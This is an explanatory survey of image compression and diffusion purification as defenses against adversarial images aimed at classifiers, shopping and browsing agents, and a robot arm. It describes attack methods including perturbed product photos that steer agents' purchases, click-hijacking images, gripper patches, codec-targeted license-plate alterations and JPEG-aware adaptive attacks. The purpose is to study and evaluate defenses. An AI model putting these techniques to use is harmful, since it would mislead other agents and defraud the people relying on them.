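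Applying a learned codec repeatedly does more damage to the picture. In the April paper's examples, three rounds of HiFiC at its lowest quality removed most of the color, and ELIC produced black and red patches. Chen and Ma also found visible damage after 50 rounds of an early learned codec, but not after 50 rounds of JPEG.

Repeating CRDR helped modestly against weaker attacks. The most effective attack again used fewer rounds than the defense, which is further evidence that CRDR's gradients are partly masked.

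### Diffusion models and robust classifiers

Diffusion models can also clean an image by rebuilding a realistic picture, adding random noise and then removing it in many small steps. Räber and colleagues compared CRDR at high realism with published results for two such defenses. At 4/255, the diffusion defenses had accuracies of 38.7% and 42.2%, compared with 35.9% for CRDR. CRDR processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while one of the diffusion defenses took over an hour.

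However, the 35.9% comes from the ten-step attack, and longer attacks cut CRDR's accuracy to 19.2%. The same table includes two adversarially trained classifiers, with accuracies of 33.2% and 28.0%, although its caption describes all the competing defenses as diffusion-based.

Räber and colleagues then attacked a diffusion defense themselves, shortened to nine cleaning steps. They started from 64 correctly classified images and ran 100 attack steps at 8/255. In the second half of the run, an average of 28.1% of these images were still classified correctly. After adjusting for mistakes on clean images, the accuracy is about 20%. They call that only slightly better than CRDR, but CRDR scored 8.9% at the same budget and number of steps.

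The gap nearly disappears under a stricter count. The diffusion defense is random, so the same image can be classified correctly on one attempt and misclassified on the next. Only 14.1% of the 64 images were never misclassified during the attack, or about 10% after the same adjustment. This count is more relevant if an attacker can try repeatedly. Both figures are rough because there were so few images. The attack took two days on two high-end processors.

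CRDR made classifiers that were already robust less accurate. Räber and colleagues put the codec in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers that resist adversarial attacks, and every model lost accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Under attacks of strength 4/255, the models scored between 58% and 71% without CRDR and 4 to 6 points lower with it.

Räber and colleagues suggest that compression removes details the robust models have learned to use, or that these models have adapted too closely to uncompressed images. The robust models without a codec still did far better than an ordinary classifier with one. A learned codec is therefore mainly worth considering when the operator cannot replace or retrain the model.

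### Attacks on the codec itself

A codec made of neural networks can also be attacked. Chen and Ma looked for small changes to a photograph that would make its decompressed version as different as possible from the normal one. They tested eight codec designs, including Hyperprior and HiFiC, on 24 standard photographs. The changes were typically about 2.5 brightness levels.

Every codec amplified the deliberate perturbation. The mean squared difference between the two decompressed images was 10 to 110 times that between the two inputs, which corresponds to typical errors of about 8 to 27 levels. The codecs did not amplify random noise of the same size, and tended to suppress it. How a codec handles random noise is therefore a poor guide to how it handles a deliberate perturbation.

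JPEG can amplify a change at a rounding boundary, but the restored coefficient never moves by more than the original change plus one quantization step, and a brightness change affects only its own 8×8 block. Learned codecs have no comparable built-in limits.

Chen and Ma also made the error produce a result they chose. In street photographs, they altered the area around a license plate so slightly that the plate looked the same, but after compression it showed different characters. A model or a person reading the decompressed photo would get the wrong number. The original photo would not have misled them, so the filter itself created the misleading content.

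Newer codecs have the same weakness. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) attacked three learned codecs with changes of typically less than one brightness level, and the decompressed pictures had typical errors of about 14 levels. An older type of attack, with changes of about 2.5 levels, left errors of around 90 levels on one of the codecs. The published T-MLA algorithm does not round the altered colors to whole levels, as saving an ordinary image file would, so it is unclear how much of its attack would survive in an uploaded file.

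In a related attack, two different images compress to exactly the same bits, so the decoder returns the same picture for both. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) introduced this problem for learned codecs. Such a collision would be serious for a filter because the model could not tell the two images apart.

These weaknesses may soon matter outside research, because JPEG AI, the first international standard for a fully learned image codec, came out in 2025. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) compared the robustness of three development versions with that of nine other families of learned codecs. JPEG AI was relatively robust and improved between versions, but attacks still succeeded. Perturbations made for one version also worked on others, so updating the codec may not stop an existing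 attack.

### Are realistic codecs easier or harder to attack?

A larger benchmark seems to contradict the claim that realism helps. In *NIC-RobustBench*, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) attacked ten codec families and used VMAF, a visual quality score from 0 to 100, to measure how much the codecs amplified a perturbation. When the attack aimed to distort the decompressed picture, the average amplification was 3.6 points for Hyperprior, 7.7 and 9.7 for two configurations of JPEG AI, 11.9 for ELIC, 15.6 for HiFiC, and 40.1 for CDC, which rebuilds images with a diffusion model.

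The two codecs designed to produce realistic pictures were thus the easiest to distort. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that generative codecs rely on a description of the entire image, so a small change can alter the whole picture. They add that larger networks were generally more vulnerable, and HiFiC and CDC are among the largest, so size may explain part of the difference.

The benchmark and *Keep It Real* measure different kinds of failure. If an attack makes a codec generate different leaves on a tree, the picture changes a great deal, but a classifier can still recognize the tree. Räber and colleagues observed something similar in CRDR at high realism, where attacks altered the generated texture but the results still looked natural.

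Tests with classifiers support this explanation. When Bychkov and colleagues passed the distorted pictures to a ResNet-50, accuracy changed by at most 7 points for all but one of the codec settings they tested. It changed by 19 points for one setting of QRes-VAE, another generative codec. When Räber and colleagues attacked CRDR at high realism at 4/255, classifier accuracy was 55.7% if the attack targeted only the codec and 35.9% if it targeted the codec and classifier together. A realistic codec can therefore make a classifier's answer harder to change even when the codec's own output is easy to distort.

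This is less reassuring for tasks that depend on exact details, such as reading a price or license plate, where one wrong digit matters. In the benchmark, attacks on codecs damaged object detection more than classification, perhaps because a detector also has to locate each object. These studies used photographs, so they do not show how often a learned codec would corrupt a screenshot.

Learned codecs can also make serious errors without an attacker. Bychkov and colleagues show an ordinary photograph on which JPEG AI produced severe artifacts like those an attack causes. An operator would need to look for such failures as well as measure average accuracy.

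A learned codec can spread a change beyond the place where the attacker made it, which may also cause problems with screenshots. Chen and Ma's attack on license plates worked better when they also allowed small changes in the background. If an operator compresses a whole webpage at once, an altered product photo might affect how the codec rebuilds the text or pictures next to it. Compressing each image separately would avoid this, but an agent that receives only a screenshot may not be able to separate the images.

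Keeping the codec's details secret might help against some attackers. Bychkov and colleagues tried two gradient-free attacks, with 10,000 queries to each codec per image, and both had a negligible effect. But a standard such as JPEG AI has to be public for different devices to read the same files, so attackers can study it on their own computers.

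## JPEG as a defense for web, computer-use and robot agents

Most of the experiments with learned codecs, and most of those with JPEG, used image classifiers. Between September 2025 and October 2026, four papers tested JPEG as a defense for larger systems: a chat model, shopping agents, browsing agents and a robot arm. All four mainly present attacks and test JPEG only briefly. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the attacker had not prepared for compression.

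| System | What the attacker alters | JPEG quality | Success without JPEG | Success with JPEG | Same outcome with no attack | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model judging a photo | The whole photo, up to 16/255 | 80 | 74.1% | 48.2% | 18.5% | Not measured |
| Same | Same | 30 | 74.1% | 29.6% | 18.5% | Not measured |
| Shopping agents, average of four models | One product photo, up to 8/255 | 75 | 87.2% | 22.6% | 20.8% | Not measured |
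| Browsing agents, average of four setups | One image on the page, up to 16/255 | 75 | 91.9% | 75.2% | 0% | 10.7 points |
| Robot arm in simulation | A small visible patch, any pixel values | 50 | About 100% | 2% | 0% | 16 points or more at the worst setting |

### Faint changes to a single photo

In *Phi*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered photos so that a model would speak badly of what they show. In their JPEG tests, LLaVA-1.5 was given a picture of a city and had to choose between a critical and a favorable written answer. It picked the critical answer 18.5% of the time with the original photo and 74.1% with the altered one. JPEG at quality 80 removed about half of that increase, and quality 30 removed about four-fifths. LLaVA-1.5 only chats, but the same bias could sway an agent that is choosing a travel destination.

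The percentages fit a test of 54 questions, so the gap between the two quality settings is ten answers. Lan and colleagues did not compress the original photo for comparison. Compression may change some answers by itself, so we don't know how much of the remaining effect at quality 30 comes from the attack.

Seip and Hein tested JPEG in their mock webshop, where the attacker controls one of five product photos. The next table gives the percentage of runs in which each model chose the attacker's product. These figures are for the system prompt they used to build the attack, so the average without JPEG is higher than the 83.7% they measured across all prompts.

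| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack, quality 90 | Attack, quality 75 | Attack built for JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 93.3 | 26.3 | 21.6 | 53.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9 | 82.5 | 24.8 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2 | 97.7 | 28.3 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| EvoCUA | 21.6 | 75.4 | 32.4 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Average | 20.8 | 87.2 | 28.0 | 22.6 | 41.3 |

Even JPEG quality 90, which barely changes how a photo looks, removed most of the effect. At quality 75, three of the four models returned to about their rate without an attack. JPEG worked far better here than two prompt-based defenses. When Seip and Hein prompted Qwen3-VL to reconsider its choice, it still picked the attacker's product in 66.6% of runs, and the other three models changed their choice even less often.

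JPEG's model of human vision does not seem to explain this success, because almost any strong enough disturbance broke the perturbation. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels brought the average down to 23.0%, and a light blur brought it down to 25.2%.

Seip and Hein doubt that such filters are practical, partly because JPEG at quality 75 changed some color values by as much as 101 levels, while the attacker could change them by only 8. This comparison matters little for a defense, because the defender doesn't have to stay within the attacker's limit. Their concern that compression may stop an agent from reading small text is more serious, but they did not measure this effect.

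### A web attack that mostly survives

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* reports a much less favorable result. Its attack, WebMirage, also alters one picture on a page, such as a product thumbnail or a tutor's profile photo. The researchers tested it on 2,250 tasks across 13 live public websites and a sandbox shop. The agents receive a screenshot and a list of labeled page elements, and they answer with an action and a label. An attack counted as successful only if the browser then clicked the attacker's element.

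The researchers kept only tasks that the agent, when not under attack, completed correctly without choosing the attacker's target, so the target's selection rate without an attack is 0% and clean accuracy starts at 100%. Compressing every product image at quality 75 reduced attack success from 91.9% to 75.2% and clean accuracy to 89.3%.

JPEG compression stopped about 17 of every 100 attacks but caused about 11 mistakes per 100 ordinary tasks. If all mistakes count equally, it prevents more mistakes than it causes only when at least 39% of tasks involve an attacked image. That threshold would be higher if the agent sometimes chose wrongly after an attack failed. Blurring the images stopped fewer attacks, leaving the attack success rate at 82.5%, but it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks, which makes it the better trade-off in this test.

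JPEG still lowered WebMirage's success rate more than three defenses that monitor the agent instead of cleaning its input. One checks the page's text for malicious instructions, another compares the agent's reading of an image with an independent caption, and the third assesses whether a proposed action is risky. WebMirage succeeded in 86.5% to 91.9% of cases against these defenses.

### A patch in a robot's view

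*DRIFT* describes an attack on robot-control models, chiefly π0, which turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. The attacker puts a patch on the robot's gripper, where it covers about 2% of the wrist camera's picture. The patch's colors are unrestricted, so people can see it, although they may not recognize it as an attack. In simulation, the patch made the robot fail almost every task it could otherwise complete. In the runs the researchers traced, the gripper closed long before it reached an object.

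The tests covered five JPEG settings and four sets of tasks. At quality 75 and above, the patch still made 75–100% of tasks fail in two sets and 38–94% in a third. At quality 50 and below, it made 0–12% of tasks fail in those three sets. In the fourth set, which has the longest tasks, the failure rate fell to 16–21% and stayed there even at quality 10.

Longer tasks give a weakened patch more chances to disrupt a movement. An untrained patch of random colors also caused about 9% of the long tasks to fail, by getting in the way or distracting the model, so some of these failures may be unrelated to the optimized pattern.

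The failure rates count only tasks that the robot completes under the same compression without the patch, so they exclude failures caused by compression itself. With compression and no patch, the robot completed 71–100% of tasks, depending on the setting. Without compression, it had completed at least 87% of tasks in every set, so compression lowered the completion rate by 16 points or more in at least one setting. That drop matters for a robot, but it is far smaller than the drop from an attack that makes nearly every task fail.

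### When the attacker includes JPEG

Only the webshop and robot studies also tested an attacker who prepared for JPEG. Seip and Hein replaced the codec with a smooth approximation while searching for the perturbation, then tested the photos with real JPEG at quality 75. The attack's average success rate rose from 22.6% to 41.3%. This recovered an average of 29% of what compression had taken away, though Seip and Hein describe it as a large part. The share ranged from 17% for GLM-4.6V to 44% for Qwen3-VL.

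Partial recovery may be enough for a dishonest seller. An agent that picks the altered product in 41.3% of runs buys it twice as often as it otherwise would, and an agent based on Qwen3-VL buys it almost three times as often.

In the robot test at quality 50, including JPEG compression in the attacker's search raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 28.7%. *DRIFT* reasonably concludes that compression is a simple way to reduce the danger but not a complete defense.

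A better search could raise both numbers. Räber and colleagues found in tests on classifiers that an attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker approximates JPEG, and neither agent study compared several approximations. The figures for the chat model and for WebMirage come from attackers who did not prepare for JPEG at all, so they show even less about what a determined attacker could do.

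### Why the results differ so much

At the same nominal quality of 75, JPEG almost eliminated the attack on shopping agents but left four-fifths of WebMirage's successes intact. None of the papers changed one factor at a time under compression, so any explanation of the difference has to compare separate experiments.

The difference in budget probably explains a good part of the gap. WebMirage could change each color value by up to 16 levels, and the webshop attack by only 8. If a perturbation changes brightness by its full budget and spreads its energy evenly over JPEG's 64 wave patterns, a change of 8 levels exceeds half a quantization step for 21 of the patterns at quality 75, while a change of 16 does so for 37. More of the larger perturbation can therefore survive compression. The larger budget also makes the attack stronger without a filter, where WebMirage succeeded on shopping tasks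 73.2% of the time at 8/255 and 93.8% at 16/255.

But the perturbation budget can't explain why JPEG weakened the attack on the chat model more than it weakened WebMirage. Both attacks used a budget of 16/255, and both studies included LLaVA-1.5. At quality 80, the chat-model attack, an altered city photo, kept about 53% of its effect, measured as the increase over the rate without an attack. WebMirage kept 82% under slightly stronger compression.

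One likely reason is how the attackers trained their perturbations. Lan and colleagues optimized the city photo by itself, always in the same form, and varied only the questions. WebMirage moved the picture around the page during optimization and changed what appeared next to it. The slots on a page could also differ slightly in size, so the picture could appear at slightly different scales. Optimizing under these conditions favors patterns that don't depend on exact pixel positions, which are also more likely to survive a codec.

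But varied training alone is not enough. Seip and Hein also averaged over all five positions and kept replacing the competing products, and their attack still collapsed. The fixed size of their product tile may have allowed more delicate patterns, but the smaller budget is at least as plausible an explanation for the collapse.

The attacks also differ in what they try to make the model do. The browsing agents' software extracts only the action and the label from what the model writes. WebMirage therefore concentrates on the pieces of text that determine the click, on average about 10 instead of 88, which raised success without JPEG from 70.4% to 91.9%. A perturbation that needs to influence only a short label may be stronger than necessary, so it can still change the click after JPEG removes some of its signal. Seip and Hein tried to change the click less directly, by redirecting the model's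 attention during a passage of written reasoning.

Changing the tone of a whole written answer seems to take a stronger signal than changing a choice. Lan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score free-text answers from 1 to 5 by how well they matched the attacker's aim. Answers about the clean city photo scored 1.06, compared with 2.22 for a perturbation of 8/255 and 4.00 for one of 16/255. Seip and Hein controlled most product choices at 8/255, but the comparison is loose because the models and methods differ. Lan and colleagues tested JPEG only on the two-answer version, and compression might weaken the effect on free text even more.

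Visible patches might seem certain to survive JPEG, because they can exceed any quantization step. The evidence is more mixed. Lan and colleagues tested two visible attacks on landscape photos, a patch covering a quarter of the picture and a patterned border around it:

| Attack on the chat model | No attack | No JPEG | Quality 80 | Quality 30 | Share of effect left at quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
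| Faint change to the whole photo | 18.5% | 74.1% | 48.2% | 29.6% | 20% |
| Visible patch | 28.3% | 45.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Visible border | 28.3% | 53.3% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 20% |

The patch kept the largest share of its effect, but the border lost the same share as the faint perturbation. These shares are rough because they come from only 60 questions about landscapes. They suggest that visibility protects an attack less than large size or a coarse pattern does.

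The robot patch is visible but small, at 32 by 32 pixels, and two other measurements may explain why it failed so abruptly at low JPEG quality. A gray version needed pixel changes about twice as large as a colored one, so the colored patch gets much of its strength from color, which JPEG stores coarsely. The patch also broke at most 8.2% of tasks when the attacker could change its pixels by up to about 13 levels, but 97% when the limit was about 26 levels. Compression may therefore stop such a patch by weakening it below a threshold, without erasing it completely.

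### Photos that a website has already compressed

Websites commonly recompress sellers' photos and make smaller copies for search results, so a buyer's agent seldom sees exactly the file the seller saved. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested whether this kind of processing stops attacks on software that detects AI-generated pictures. JPEG at quality 90 helped the detectors slightly. Stronger compression hurt their performance on unattacked images so much that the benefit disappeared, and they generally still misjudged fakes altered by the attack.

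A site's own compression removes perturbations too fragile to survive it, so those that reach an agent have already survived at least one round. A seller can speed up this selection by downloading the published picture, testing it on a private copy of a model, and replacing it if the perturbation no longer works.

A defender who then applies JPEG again at the same quality may gain little, just as repeated rounds of JPEG added little protection for a classifier. This holds only while both compressions use the same 8×8 blocks. If the browser shows the photo at another size or position, the agent's filter divides it into different blocks and may remove more of the signal.

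Neither study of web agents uploaded images to a real site. Seip and Hein saved their photos as PNG, a lossless format. WebMirage inserted the altered images in its own browser so that no real site would receive them. Both attacks therefore had easier conditions than they would have on a site that recompresses images.

The filter's benefit may look larger than it is for the same reason. If a shop already compressed photos at quality 90, Seip and Hein's unprepared attack would succeed about 28% of the time before any filter was applied. A filter at quality 75 would lower this by roughly 5 points, compared with 65 points in their experiment. A prepared attacker would include the shop's compression in the search.

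### What developers do to incoming images

Agent developers already alter many images before a model reads them, mostly by shrinking them. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends shrinking screenshots before sending them so that the model clicks accurately, and calls this the most effective single improvement. If the service shrinks a screenshot and the developer's software doesn't account for it, the model's click positions refer to the smaller image instead of the actual screen. For the Claude 4.6 models, since replaced by newer ones, the limits were 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total.

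In one of Anthropic's examples, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels shrinks to 1456 by 819. Anthropic's service shrinks ordinary oversized images automatically, but it rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools, so developers have to shrink those themselves.

Shrinking an image also filters it. At 1456 pixels across, the image can't hold waves shorter than about 2.6 original pixels, so a pixel-level checkerboard is lost. Much longer waves pass through almost unchanged. Lan and colleagues found that halving the size of the altered city photo cut the attack's success from 74.1% to 31.5%, about the same reduction as JPEG at quality 30.

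That attack was not designed to survive resizing. Attackers can easily include resizing in their search because it has no rounding step as coarse as JPEG's. Seip and Hein included it, as did WebMirage, because the models they attacked routinely resize images. Their success rates without JPEG therefore already reflect any protection that resizing provides.

The need for accuracy can also lead developers to preserve more image detail. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide recommends sending screenshots at their original resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this improves click accuracy. Full resolution also preserves fine patterns that a smaller copy would lose. For reading documents, Cohere's *Document Parsing* guide suggests WebP, a newer image format, at quality 90 in most cases. For tables and financial papers, it advises PNG or JPEG at quality 95 to keep thin lines and cell borders intact.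 These settings compress images much less than the ones that stopped the robot patch.

Operators who want stronger compression can apply it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept JPEG and PNG files, so an operator can compress each screenshot before sending it. An operator could also run the screenshot through a learned codec and send the decompressed picture as a PNG.

Nobody appears to have published a test of an agent whose images first pass through a learned codec. The closest evidence probably comes from diffusion-based purifiers, which Lin and colleagues compared with JPEG in a webshop, with both defenses lowering performance on clean images by about the same amount. Räber and colleagues' results for realistic codecs come from classifiers, so they don't show how well an agent could read prices and sizes from a decompressed screenshot.

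## Cleaning screenshots at full resolution without losing the text

Screenshots leave less room for filtering errors than ordinary photographs, because an agent's choice can depend on a single digit or one product photo. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in their webshop, where an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B has to pick the one product of five that matches a name in the search box. The agent chose correctly on 93% of clean pages. When the researchers blanked out the matching product's photo, accuracy fell to 21%, about the level of guessing. Blanking out one of the other photos made no real difference.

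Lin and colleagues call such a region the decisive element. In their second task, which uses TextVQA, a public collection of photographs with questions about the writing in them, the decisive element is a few words. An attack with a budget of 8/255 that changed only the strokes of letters made the agent answer wrongly on 64% of 50 images. Changing an equal area elsewhere worked on only 1 of 21 images. The search ran longer for the letters, but with equal search effort the gap was still 38 percentage points. A filter therefore has to clean the same pixels that the agent most needs preserved.

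### Adding noise and taking it away

Lin and colleagues studied diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the approach as DiffPure. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the perturbation.

Adding the noise follows a simple formula:

z = √(1 − σ²) · x + σ · u

Here x is the image, u is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the noise level. Suppose color values run from −1 to 1 and σ is 0.5. A perturbation of 8/255 then measures 0.063 and shrinks to 0.054, about a ninth of the noise's typical size, so the noise masks it in any single pixel. A perturbation of 64/255 shrinks to 0.43, which is almost the noise's typical size.

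But noise cancels out when averaged over neighboring pixels. Over a square of 10 by 10 pixels, it averages to about 0.05, which is too little to hide even the fainter perturbation if that perturbation pushes the whole square in one direction. Slow waves should therefore be harder to remove this way, as they are with JPEG. But thin, pale letters cover few pixels, so noise can hide them as thoroughly as it hides an attack, and the diffusion model then has to fill in what is missing. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes how too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the content.

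The same two steps can serve as a codec. Theis, Hoffman and colleagues built one called DiffC in *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (2022). It transmits the noisy image z, and the receiver denoises it. Noise limits how much information gets through, much as rounding does in JPEG. In the simplest case, where x is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, z carries −log₂ σ bits about x. That is one bit at σ = 0.5 and half a bit at σ = 0.71, so the noise level works like a quality setting. A purifier does nearly the same computation but doesn't have to store or send a file.

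DiffC also has the realism that HiFiC and CRDR aim for. As *Few-step Generative Models as Lossy Compression* (2026) explains, its output would be statistically indistinguishable from real images if the diffusion model had learned their distribution perfectly. That guarantee applies to images as a group, so DiffC could still change the price on a particular price tag.

### What shrinking does to text

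Many diffusion models work on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and earlier purifiers resized every image to fit. On a page of 960 by 540 pixels, this shrinks a letter 8 pixels wide and 16 high to about 2 pixels wide and 8 high, which is too small to tell most letters apart. Lin and colleagues kept the original resolution by cutting the image into overlapping 256 by 256 tiles, purifying each one and blending the results.

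The purifier they examined most closely is Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which adds more noise to regions that attract a model's attention and less to the rest. They call their fast version DC-4 because it runs the diffusion model four times per tile, while the original runs it 200 times. On unattacked TextVQA images, purification lowered accuracy by 35.7 points with resizing and 4.0 points with tiles. On 1,000 further questions, the losses were 41.5 and 5.9 points.

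The 4.0-point loss depends on voting over 20 purified copies of each image. DC-4's noise is random, so each copy is slightly different, and the agent answered the question for every copy and took the most common answer. (The resized version used eight copies.) When Lin and colleagues scored four copies separately and averaged the scores, DC-4 lowered the score by 10.8 points, so an agent that purifies each photo once will probably lose about 11 points. Producing 20 copies takes about 28 seconds on a high-end processor, before the model reads any of them.

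Tiles also helped less with another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Resizing lowered its TextVQA score by 58.8 points. With DC-4 and tiles, the drop was 32.3 points smaller, or about 26.5 points. Lin and colleagues rightly present this as confirmation that resizing is harmful, but a 26.5-point drop would rule out DC-4 for most reading tasks too.

Two gentler purifiers did much better on the same model. SSNI, which estimates how much noise each image needs, lowered the score by 2.1 points. DiffCAP, which adds noise until the model's internal description of the image stops changing much, lowered it by 0.1. The amount of noise therefore seems to matter as much as the resolution. The diffusion model may also be part of the problem, since it was trained on ImageNet photographs, in which small print is rarely the main subject.

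Gentle purification may be enough for faint attacks on text. Lin and colleagues attacked 126 TextVQA photos at 8/255, using perturbations built without knowledge of the purifiers. Accuracy was 22.8% without a filter, 87.6% with DC-4 and 84.7% with SSNI. With JPEG at quality 20 it was 66.9%, but it fell to 57.1% when the set of attacks included one trained to survive JPEG at qualities down to 10. The attacker still didn't know which filter was in use.

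### Protecting a product photo

The webshop attacks altered the photo of one wrong product with a budget of 64/255, which is large enough for the changes to be visible. Two annotators recognized the altered products at least as well as the clean ones.

Lin and colleagues prepared eight perturbations per page on the undefended model, five restricted to low frequencies and three trained to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. To imitate a shop's handling of uploaded photos, they halved the photo's size, compressed it at JPEG quality 75 and enlarged it again. The low-frequency perturbations steered the agent on 41 of 60 pages before this processing and on only 2 afterward. The three trained to survive processing dropped from 37 pages to 31. Evidently, low-frequency perturbations can stop working on the model even though low frequencies survive a codec better than fine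 patterns do.

To compare filters at equal clean cost, the researchers chose the setting of each simple filter whose clean cost was closest to DC-4's 3.0 points without exceeding it. The table also includes two other purifiers and JPEG at quality 10, which gave the best protection of any simple filter. All figures except the clean cost are percentages of attacked pages on which the agent chose correctly.

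| Filter | Clean cost, points | Web-hardened perturbations | Same, after the shop's processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 68.3 |
| Colors reduced to 3 bits | 3.0 | 40.0 | 66.7 |
| Random noise of 8 levels | 2.5 | 33.8 | 65.8 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3 | Not reported |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7 | 88.3 |

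DC-4 kept 45 points more accuracy than the best simple filter that lost about as much accuracy on clean pages. The matching is approximate, because one page in 200 changes the clean loss by half a point, and JPEG at quality 75 appeared to lose more (4.0 points) than the harsher quality 60. But JPEG at quality 10 fell well short of DC-4 despite losing more than twice as much accuracy on clean pages, so a different match would hardly close the gap. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DC-4 reached 78.3% and the best matched simple filter reached 28.3%.

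JPEG's measured effectiveness depends heavily on the attack. When Lin and colleagues ran Seip and Hein's attack on their own pages at 8/255, the JPEG and blur filters that had stopped it in the original study kept accuracy at 95% or more. Against the web-hardened perturbations, the same filters kept accuracy at about 30%.

Two features of the test favor purification. The product photos come from ImageNet, which the diffusion model was trained on, so the model may restore them better than it would restore a seller's own pictures. The agent also only has to match a photo to a name, so garbling the prices and ratings on the product cards would not lower its score. The 3.0-point drop on clean screenshots therefore applies only to recognizing products, and the TextVQA results are a better guide for an agent that compares prices.

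Speed is less of an obstacle in the shop than on TextVQA. The agent combined its scores from four purified copies of each page. This takes about four seconds per page with DC-4 and about three minutes with the original 200-step version. Both versions gave about the same protection and reduced performance on clean pages by about the same amount.

### When the attacker knows about the purifier

Lin and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker the exact page, including the competing products, and 60 search steps. For JPEG, the attacker used BPDA, the substitute-gradient method. For the purifiers, it passed the gradient through every run of the diffusion model and averaged over fresh noise. The middle column below shows results for the worst of all eight prepared perturbations.

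| Filter | Attacker unaware of the filter | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise of 16 levels | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

(DC-4 scores slightly higher here than against the three hardened perturbations alone, which should be impossible for a worst case over a larger set. The purifier's randomness probably accounts for the difference of one or two pages.)

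JPEG lost nearly all its protection, as it had on classifiers. With DC-4, 57.5% of the pages withstood the attack, but this is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because a better search might break some of those pages. Effective attacks on purifiers are especially hard to find because the purifier's noise changes at every step, and this attack averaged over only two draws per step.

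To check how far the search was from finished, Lin and colleagues continued it to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a fresh start. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the 50.8% in the table is probably too high. With DC-4, it fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, which is mildly reassuring, although the first 60 steps had almost always failed on these pages.

They also varied the budget on 10 pages. A larger budget permits everything a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise with it. DC-4's measured accuracy was 70% at 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The small rise could be due to chance or an imperfect search. Lin and colleagues report neither check for DC-4 with more noise. That version's measured accuracy of 80.8% could mean that a little extra noise makes the defense much more secure while lowering clean accuracy by 5.3 points, or that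 the noise mainly made the search harder.

The test is harsher than reality in one respect. A seller rarely knows which products will appear beside the altered photo, and a perturbation that must work on many pages is harder to find than one built for a single page.

### Trying to locate the attack first

If a purifier could locate the perturbation and measure its strength, it could apply heavy noise there and leave the rest of the page unchanged. DC and SSNI both attempt something like this, but it didn't help either of them in the webshop.

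DC uses a mask to apply its higher noise level to the 15% of the page that most strongly activates the vision encoder. Using the lower level on the whole page instead reduced accuracy under attack from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. On 273 further pages, the gap was 1.6 points. Using the higher level on the whole page lowered accuracy on clean pages by another 8.5 points and didn't improve protection.

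SSNI estimates an attack's strength as a noise level, but a low-frequency perturbation raised that estimate by only about 1%, from 0.0785 to 0.0793, on tiles covering the altered photo. The estimator apparently could not distinguish the perturbation's slow wave of color from ordinary photographic content. A fixed noise level of 0.175 reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount as SSNI but kept 75.0% accuracy under attack, compared with SSNI's 56.7%.

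SSNI's estimates had some value, since a fixed noise level equal to their average, 0.048, kept only 33.3%. SSNI probably put more noise on photos than on blank parts of the page, which means it was finding the pictures, an easier task than finding the attack.

Even a perfect estimate of location would have saved little accuracy on these tasks. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photos, accuracy on clean pages fell 1.05 times as much as when they purified the whole page. Purifying everything except the photos lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Results on TextVQA were similar for the parts of the image that contain text. The element the agent uses to decide is also the attacker's best target and the place where purification does its damage, so sparing the rest of the image saves little accuracy.

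This coincidence depends partly on the tasks. Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest of five similar shirts, and a seller alters a photo to distract it from the prices. The attack would be in the photo, while the information the agent needs would be in the text. Purifying just the photos could then preserve accuracy, and it would require only a way to recognize them. Neither task in the study tests this.

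### Text that comes back clear but wrong

The accuracy losses on clean screenshots reported above count wrong answers but don't show what the agent saw. Cleaning may blur a word or replace it with a different, sharp one. The second error is more dangerous because neither the agent nor a person checking the cleaned screenshot has any reason to doubt the word.

Office scanners produced errors of this kind long before anyone compressed images with neural networks. In July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine and found that the scan listed one room as about 22 square meters and a much larger room next to it as 14. His account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, also shows a cost table in which 65 had become 85. He noticed that error only because the numbers should have been in ascending order.

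Text recognition was switched off, so the errors came from compression. To save space, the machine's software cut the page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, stored one patch per group and pasted it in wherever the group occurred. When the software put a 6 in a group of 8s, the scan showed a sharp 8 instead. The image format, JBIG2, allows software to store the differences between patches to correct such errors, but Xerox's software apparently left this step out. The fault had existed for eight years on hundreds of thousands of machines. In 2015, Germany's information-security agency banned JBIG2 for archiving.

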